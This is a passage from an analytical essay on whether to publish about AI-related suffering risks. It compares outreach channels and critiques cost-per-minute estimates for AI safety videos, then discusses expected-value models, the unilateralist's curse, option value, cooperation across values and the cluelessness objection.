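The ratings show that busy specialists didn't feel they had wasted their time, but not what they understood or whether they later made any AI system safer. People who accept an invitation also tend to be polite when they rate the event. The foundation reported that several researchers became more involved in relevant work after its workshops. That is stronger evidence than a score out of five, though the foundation didn't say how many would have done so anyway.

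A course reaches more people than a workshop and can take even longer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 online course takes 20 to 28 hours in total, at least 120 times the length of the Rational Animations video. Someone who draws the extinction inference in the first week can raise it with an organiser in the second week.

The table compares the channels. Its entries are judgements based on these examples, and a particular article or video may do better or worse.

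| Channel | Depth | Self-selection | Chance to correct mistakes | Ease of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story or short clip | Very low | Weak, since many people see it by chance | Very small | High, and the headline often travels alone |
| Ten-minute animation | Low to moderate | Moderate | Small, through notes and comments | High |
| Recorded talk | Moderate | Strong in the room, weaker online | Good in the room, small afterwards | High if it has a vivid story |
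| Long article | High | Fairly strong | Good, since the author can revise it | Moderate |
| Forum discussion | Varies | Strong | Good if someone knowledgeable replies | Moderate |
| Closed workshop | High | Very strong, by invitation | Very good | Low |
| Course of several weeks | Very high | Strong | Very good | Low |

A strongly self-selected audience isn't always safer to address. People who spend weeks reading about astronomical suffering are more likely than casual viewers to take abstract arguments literally, which is one of the three traits that worried Vollmer and colleagues. But course organisers get to know these people and can notice if something is wrong, whereas people who run a YouTube channel know hardly anything about their viewers.

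The table leaves out what closed channels cost a field in outside criticism and new recruits.

### What minutes watched can measure

If video has lower fidelity, its supporters can reply that it reaches far more people for the same money. Abramovitch tried to calculate how many. He estimated the minutes people had spent watching each of several AI safety channels and adjusted them for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

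Qa is the importance of the audience, where a random person counts as 1. Qf is the fidelity of the message, where a typical video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber, counts as 1. Qm, which runs from −1 to 1, is how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants people to hear. Dividing the total by the cost gives the minutes per dollar.

On this measure, good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch calculated that a dollar would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes through ordinary YouTube advertising, or 10 by paying people the average global wage to watch. Rational Animations had the most views but came eighth, with or without the quality adjustment. It had cost $4,395,132, more than all the other channels put together.

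One of the creators in the ranking disputed much of this. He said that podcast audiences watch far less than a third of each episode, about 12% for his own most popular ones, and that some channels buy many of their views through advertising. He also found that Abramovitch had underestimated the time people spent watching his TikTok clips by a factor of about ten. Correcting this raised his figure from 18 minutes per dollar to 389, or to about 160 with Abramovitch's higher estimate of his costs. An error of that size could easily change a channel's rank.

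The quality weights are even less certain. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4, partly because about 50 people he asked had all named Miles first. He had met most of them in San Francisco, and he acknowledged that this favoured people close to AI safety. Three people told him that they worked in the field because of Miles's videos, which is more useful evidence because it concerns what viewers did.

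In the forum discussion of *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, someone questioned whether a video's value grows in proportion to its length. This person would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the longer video would produce more total viewing time. Abramovitch thought he would prefer 5 or 6 million viewers of the long video to 100 million of the short one. For s-risks, the choice depends on what the short video covers. Two minutes is enough to explain that the future could contain terrible suffering, but hardly enough to explain why extinction is not the solution.

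*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* proposes further criteria for judging such videos. One of the simplest would be what people do after watching. A maker of long AI videos wrote on the forum that creators of short clips can rarely get their audience to buy a product, let alone join a protest. The creator who disputed the ranking reported that his most popular TikTok clip had 1.4 million views, that about 15% of viewers watched all of it, and that about 11,000 people began following him. That is fewer than one new follower per 100 views, and following him doesn't mean they understood what he said.

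A high view count doesn't guarantee that a video's main point came across. According to Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, two 80,000 Hours videos about AI have passed 10 million and 3 million views. They were proud of both but felt they had been "circling around the central message", so they made a third to explain the whole argument.

People nevertheless use minutes of attention to decide what to fund. Mox has advertised a three-month paid fellowship for 20 makers of AI safety videos on the grounds that each dollar yields about 120 viewer minutes. Judged by minutes alone, the 2019 Bay Area workshop would look like a very poor investment. If its 21 participants spent eight hours a day there, together they gave it about 25,000 minutes of attention. A good YouTube channel could produce that many quality-adjusted minutes for less than $170.

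Abramovitch's formula allows for such differences through the quality weights, but the person doing the calculation has to choose them. For example, a hypothetical ten-minute s-risk video that costs $30,000 and gets a million views would produce about 3.3 million minutes of viewing if people watch a third of it. With an audience weight of 4, a fidelity weight of 0.4 and a Qm of 1, it scores 176 minutes per dollar. Someone who thinks that explaining s-risks to the public is slightly harmful might set Qm at −0.2, which changes the score to −35 and means that every additional viewer makes the result worse.

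## How longtermists weigh whether to publish

Longtermists usually compare options by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. For a text about s-risks, a very simple version of this sum is

net effect = N(aB − mH)

N is the number of people the text reaches, a is the share of them who contribute something useful, and B is the average value of each contribution. m is the share who act harmfully because of the text, and H is the average harm each of them does.

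### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a video reaches a million people and one viewer in 100,000 contributes something worth 1 unit, for a total benefit of 10. If one viewer in 10 million acts harmfully and does 50 units of harm, the expected number of harmful viewers is 0.1 and the expected harm is 5, so the net effect is +5. If half as many viewers contribute and twice as many act harmfully, the net effect is −5.

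| Estimate | People reached | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 million | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| First | 10 million | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| Gloomier | 1 million | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Gloomier | 10 million | 50 | 100 | −50 |

A larger audience makes the video's net effect larger, whether that effect is good or bad. The effect is positive only if the ratio of contributors to harmful viewers (a/m) is larger than the ratio of the harm each harmful viewer does to the good each contributor does (H/B). In the first estimate, there are 100 contributors for every harmful viewer, and each harmful viewer does 50 times as much harm as a contributor does good, so the net effect is positive. In the more pessimistic estimate, there are only 25 contributors for every harmful viewer, and the net effect is negative.

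There is about a 90% chance that no viewer does harm, which leaves a net benefit of around 10, and about a 10% chance that someone does, which leaves a loss of around 40. Nobody would ever observe the average of +5. Even under the more pessimistic estimate, the chance of no harm is about 80%. So if a video's expected harm outweighed its expected benefit, its makers would still usually look back and see only the people it had helped to recruit.

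Reach can still matter if a larger audience has a different mix of people. Suppose that eight of the ten contributors come from 10,000 viewers with a technical background, and that every viewer is equally unlikely to do harm. The net value of reaching those 10,000 viewers is 8 − 0.05 = +7.95, while that of reaching the other 990,000 is 2 − 4.95 = −2.95. The video still has a net value of +5, but showing it only to the technical viewers would have been better. This is a reason to prefer narrow channels, in addition to their higher fidelity.

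### What the formula leaves out

A text can damage a group's reputation even if none of its readers does anything harmful. In an essay on considerateness, Schubert and Cotton-Barratt argue that acting considerately often has a small direct effect but a large indirect one, because it improves a whole community's reputation and the trust within it. Inconsiderate behaviour damages both. For example, a lurid video by one enthusiast could make an AI company less willing to work with the Center on Long-Term Risk, even if the Center had no part in making the video.

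The formula also counts everything readers do as an effect of the text, although some of them would have come across s-risks anyway. People who search for important problems to work on are especially likely to find another article. If six of the ten contributors would have done so, the benefit in the first estimate falls from 10 to 4. If the harmful viewer would not have found the idea elsewhere, the expected harm stays at 5 and the net effect becomes −1.

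Replaceability can also work in the author's favour. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* points out that someone who takes an opportunity that another member of their community would have taken frees up that person's time. If two careful writers were willing to explain s-risks, the one who did it would free the other to do something else.

Some harms hardly depend on the size of the audience. If an article describes a workable threat, one capable extortionist is enough, and he may be among the first hundred readers. We can add this as a fixed cost, F:

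net effect = N(aB − mH) − F

With the first estimate and a fixed harm of 3, the net effect is +2 at a million readers, zero at 600,000 and −2.5 at 100,000. So reach can change the sign of the net effect after all. Publishing a dangerous detail somewhere obscure may be worse than publishing it widely, because the harm is the same and fewer people benefit, and the obvious solution is to remove the detail.

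### The unilateralist's curse

Usually several people could publish the same idea, and each of them makes this calculation separately. Suppose ten people have a text that would in fact do more harm than good. Each judges it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that someone publishes is about 65%. In general, if n people each have a probability p of making this mistake,

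chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. The problem can arise even when nobody is selfish or reckless. In their model, everyone wants to do good and is as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it. The average estimate tends to be about right, but the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether anyone acts.

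Bostrom and his co-authors give an example that concerns publishing. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Staff at the magazine the *Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and his co-authors don't say that this was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

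Their remedy is a "principle of conformity". People who could act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can do this in several ways:

- They can share their information and reasoning, although this doesn't work if sharing the information is the very thing in dispute.
- Each can assume that they are the most optimistic person in the group and correct for it. In one version of the model, the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should act only if the value looks higher than 0.54, and with four people only if it looks higher than 1.
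- They can go on disagreeing but leave the decision to the group, for example by holding a majority vote or by imagining how one would go.

In the ten-person example, a vote cuts the chance of wrongly approving the text to only about one in 7,000, because six or more people would have to make the same mistake.

However, both the 65% and the one in 7,000 depend on people making mistakes independently. The people who write about s-risks are few, know each other and have read the same essays. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance that someone publishes would fall to 10%, but a vote would also go wrong 10% of the time. The real figures are probably in between, so the curse is weaker than in the simple example and voting does less to reduce it.

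It also matters who votes, because a vote among s-risk writers would leave out many sceptics. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought an initiative was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to carry it out. Likewise, someone who believes that writing about s-risks is harmful is unlikely to have become an s-risk writer.

### Whether people already conform too much

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues against the principle. Many admired people in history defied those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped others escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Dissenters already risk losing friends, funding and promotion, and the author thinks a general rule in favour of conformity would slow progress further.

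Bostrom and his co-authors had already raised much the same objection. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that we may remember the successes of people who act alone better than their failures. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, that may be because other pressures made people too deferential and the curse happened to offset this. The curse can still do damage where those pressures are weak.

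Those pressures fall very unevenly on people who discuss s-risks. Professional researchers depend on a few funders and have seen guidelines that urge restraint, so they may already publish too little. Someone who makes videos as a hobby faces none of this and has probably never heard of the unilateralist's curse. An appeal to conform may therefore silence the most careful writers and leave public discussion of s-risks to everyone else.

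Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse matters most where society has no later safeguards, and lists rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies as examples. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. A private draft about s-risks is similar to the drug because its readers can still stop publication, whereas a published post goes through no later check.

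One commenter on the LessWrong post advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is good advice for actions such as releasing rabbits, but it is harder to follow in writing because writers often find out what is wrong with an argument by publishing it.

### When one objection is enough

The opposite error is to block a useful text. If any one of ten people can block it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one does is again about 65%. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that all the others support.

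A conscientious author can create this problem by accident. Sending a draft to ten colleagues is sensible, but dropping it because one of them feels uneasy gives each of them a veto, and every additional reader makes the text less likely to survive. Someone who can block a text alone should lean towards letting it through, for the same reason that someone who can publish alone should lean against publishing. The author should also ask for reasons. An objection that identifies a sentence people could misuse is worth acting on even if nobody else noticed it, while a general feeling that the subject is risky should count as one vote among ten.

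### Waiting

An author who holds back a text can still publish it later, but can't make people forget it once it is out. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article on strategy for effective altruists, compares such decisions to dyeing a white cloth black. Option value is the expected value of having a choice available, and publishing gives up the choice of staying silent.

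Waiting is only useful if something changes in the meantime. Suppose an author thinks the first and gloomier estimates above are equally likely. Publishing now has an expected value of zero, because +5 and −5 cancel out. If a year of research would show which estimate is right, the author could publish only in the good case. Even if the delay reduced the value of publishing by a fifth, from 5 to 4, waiting would have an expected value of 2, because the good case occurs half the time.

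If the author is 90% sure that the first estimate is right, publishing now is worth (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 5) = 4, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. In this example, publishing now is better if the author is more than about 83% sure.

Economists call the value of waiting for information quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it depends on a combination of uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Learning more is the difficult part here, because a trial with 2,000 readers couldn't measure a risk of one in 10 million. The author would have to use milder reactions, such as distress, as a rough guide to the dangerous ones.

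MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, gives public discussion of hazardous information as an example of where people apply these arguments too simply. Reversibility is a matter of degree. Attention often fades without further coverage, and a subject may become well known a few years later anyway, so an article's effect shrinks with time. Delay also has drawbacks, since people recruited later have fewer years to work before the important decisions about AI, and a chance to influence a law may not come again.

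Silence about s-risks is also unlikely to last, because if there is some minimum chance each year that someone will take a hard-to-reverse step, someone almost certainly will eventually. With a made-up 5% chance each year that somebody makes a popular video about s-risks, the chance of at least one such video passes 50% after 14 years. Rational Animations released one in 2024, so authors can no longer keep the subject entirely out of public view by waiting. Waiting still leaves them free to decide what to add, and a small pilot, such as a reading group or a talk to 50 people, would teach them something while keeping most of that freedom.

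### Cooperation between people with different fears

The calculations so far are based on only one person's values. An article worth +5 to an author who mainly fears astronomical suffering might be worth −20 to someone who mainly fears extinction, perhaps because a gloomy passage makes readers less willing to support pandemic prevention. Suppose that without the gloomy passage the article would be worth +4 to the author and 0 to the other person. An author who counts only their own values would keep the passage, which makes the article 1 point better by those values and 20 points worse by the other person's.

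Brian Tomasik argues against this kind of calculation in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). His rule is to help people with other values, and avoid harming what they care about, when it makes a big difference to them and requires little sacrifice. He says to stop if they prove uncooperative.

His example is a fair where two clubs promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. An hour of general organising brings each club 10 new members. An hour spent on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and the other none. Each club considers the other harmful and subtracts half a point for every member its rival gains. The table gives the Emacs club's score first.

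| | Vi club helps to organise | Vi club improves its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs club helps to organise | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club improves its own booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Each club scores 10 points more by improving its own booth, whatever the other club does. But if both improve their booths, each ends up with 7.5 points instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

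Most groups meet more than once, so a club has less reason to work only on its own booth than it would if it never met the others again. Tomasik expects a club that refuses to help this year to get no help next year. People also feel grateful to those who have helped them, and a reputation for fairness brings other benefits. He adds that if thoughtful people hold different values, that is some evidence that you might come to share them after more reflection.

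People who fear extinction and people who fear astronomical suffering meet repeatedly, since they attend the same conferences, apply to the same funders and want to influence the same AI companies. Vollmer and colleagues considered careful communication one of the most cost-effective ways to help effective altruists who hope for a flourishing future, and Tomasik recommends this kind of help. In return for accepting other people's hopes for space settlement, Tomasik asks them to work harder to prevent the suffering it could cause, and to focus on making it humane and well governed rather than more likely.

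Compromise can also be better than fighting for complete control, as Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. If two equally strong groups fight and the winner takes everything, each gets half of what it wants on average. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, imagines a compromise that gives each side 80% instead. Vinding also favours compromise because polarisation may be a risk factor for s-risks, so a bitter public quarrel over whether humanity should survive could make terrible futures more likely.

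But cooperation can fail. Tomasik thinks that President Obama repeatedly made concessions to the Republicans and got nothing in return. He also warns that it is hard to tell whether an organisation changed its policy because of a bargain or would have changed it anyway. The 2019 exchange of guidelines has this problem, because an honest writer about extinction might well have admitted, even without a bargain, that a surviving civilisation could go badly. Vinding adds that people can be too accommodating because they want to fit in and fear confrontation.

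Tomasik's rule also covers only favours that require a small sacrifice. If the author believes that the gloomy passage would prevent a great deal of suffering, leaving it out is a large one, and the rule doesn't say what to do. The beings who would suffer can't bargain or retaliate, so most of the reasons for being nice to other people don't apply to them. Their interests count in the bargain only as far as someone taking part in it cares about them.

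### The cluelessness objection

All these calculations need values for a, m, B and H. According to the cluelessness objection, nobody can estimate them even roughly, because the effects that matter most lie so far in the future. We may not even know whether publishing does more good than harm.

This is worse than ordinary uncertainty. Someone who knows nothing about a coin can still reasonably treat heads and tails as equally likely, but with an article about s-risks there are serious arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Suppose we know only that m lies between one in 100 million and one in a million. If the other numbers stay as in the first estimate, the net effect could be anywhere from +9.5 to −40. Picking a middle value for m gives a definite answer, but the choice is arbitrary.

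Even B could be negative, for example if a recruit's work on alignment turned complete failures into more dangerous near misses.

This objection has changed what people in the field do. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk after becoming increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether trying to reduce s-risks decreases or increases expected suffering. For six years he had considered this work the most important thing in the world. The other members of the center's conceptual research team reached a similar view, including DiGiovanni, whose beginner's guide had defended the idea that people today can influence the long-term future. The board and the rest of the staff disagreed. Clifton's successors accepted that the low probability of s-risks makes it hard to be confident that any measure against them works, but they decided that the center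 should continue.

One common reply to cluelessness is to look for measures that seem good in many different futures. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), a Spanish-language preprint, describes cluelessness as the most persistent criticism of longtermism. It answers that longtermists don't claim to predict the future, but manage risk prudently and favour robust strategies such as more international cooperation. This assumes that we can recognise a robust strategy, which we can't do if we are truly clueless. A lasting international agreement, for example, could also keep a cruel government in power. Clifton moved part of his time to funding animal welfare and wasn't confident that even this avoided the problem.

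A more specific reply is that whoever shapes the goals of the first very powerful AI systems can influence the distant future without predicting all of it. This supports the case for working directly on such a system as an engineer much more than the case for writing an article, which must reach a suitable reader who then chooses useful work and succeeds at it. The article's effect could change from good to bad at any of these steps.

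Cluelessness isn't an argument for silence, though, because if nobody can tell whether publishing makes the distant future better or worse, nobody can tell whether silence does either. Cluelessness also weakens the case for waiting. *Hard-to-reverse decisions* notes that keeping an option open is useless if we can never learn whether to take it. Anyone who recommends delay must therefore think that the question of whether to publish is at least partly answerable.

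People who accept the objection can still judge an article by its nearer effects. One participant in the discussion of Clifton's departure thought it was enough to consider roughly the first hundred years, because later effects would be negligible. An author who took this view would ask whether the article informs its readers honestly, whether it frightens them needlessly, and whether it makes anyone more likely to hurt people alive today. Each distressed reader would then matter far more than in a calculation dominated by astronomical numbers of future beings.
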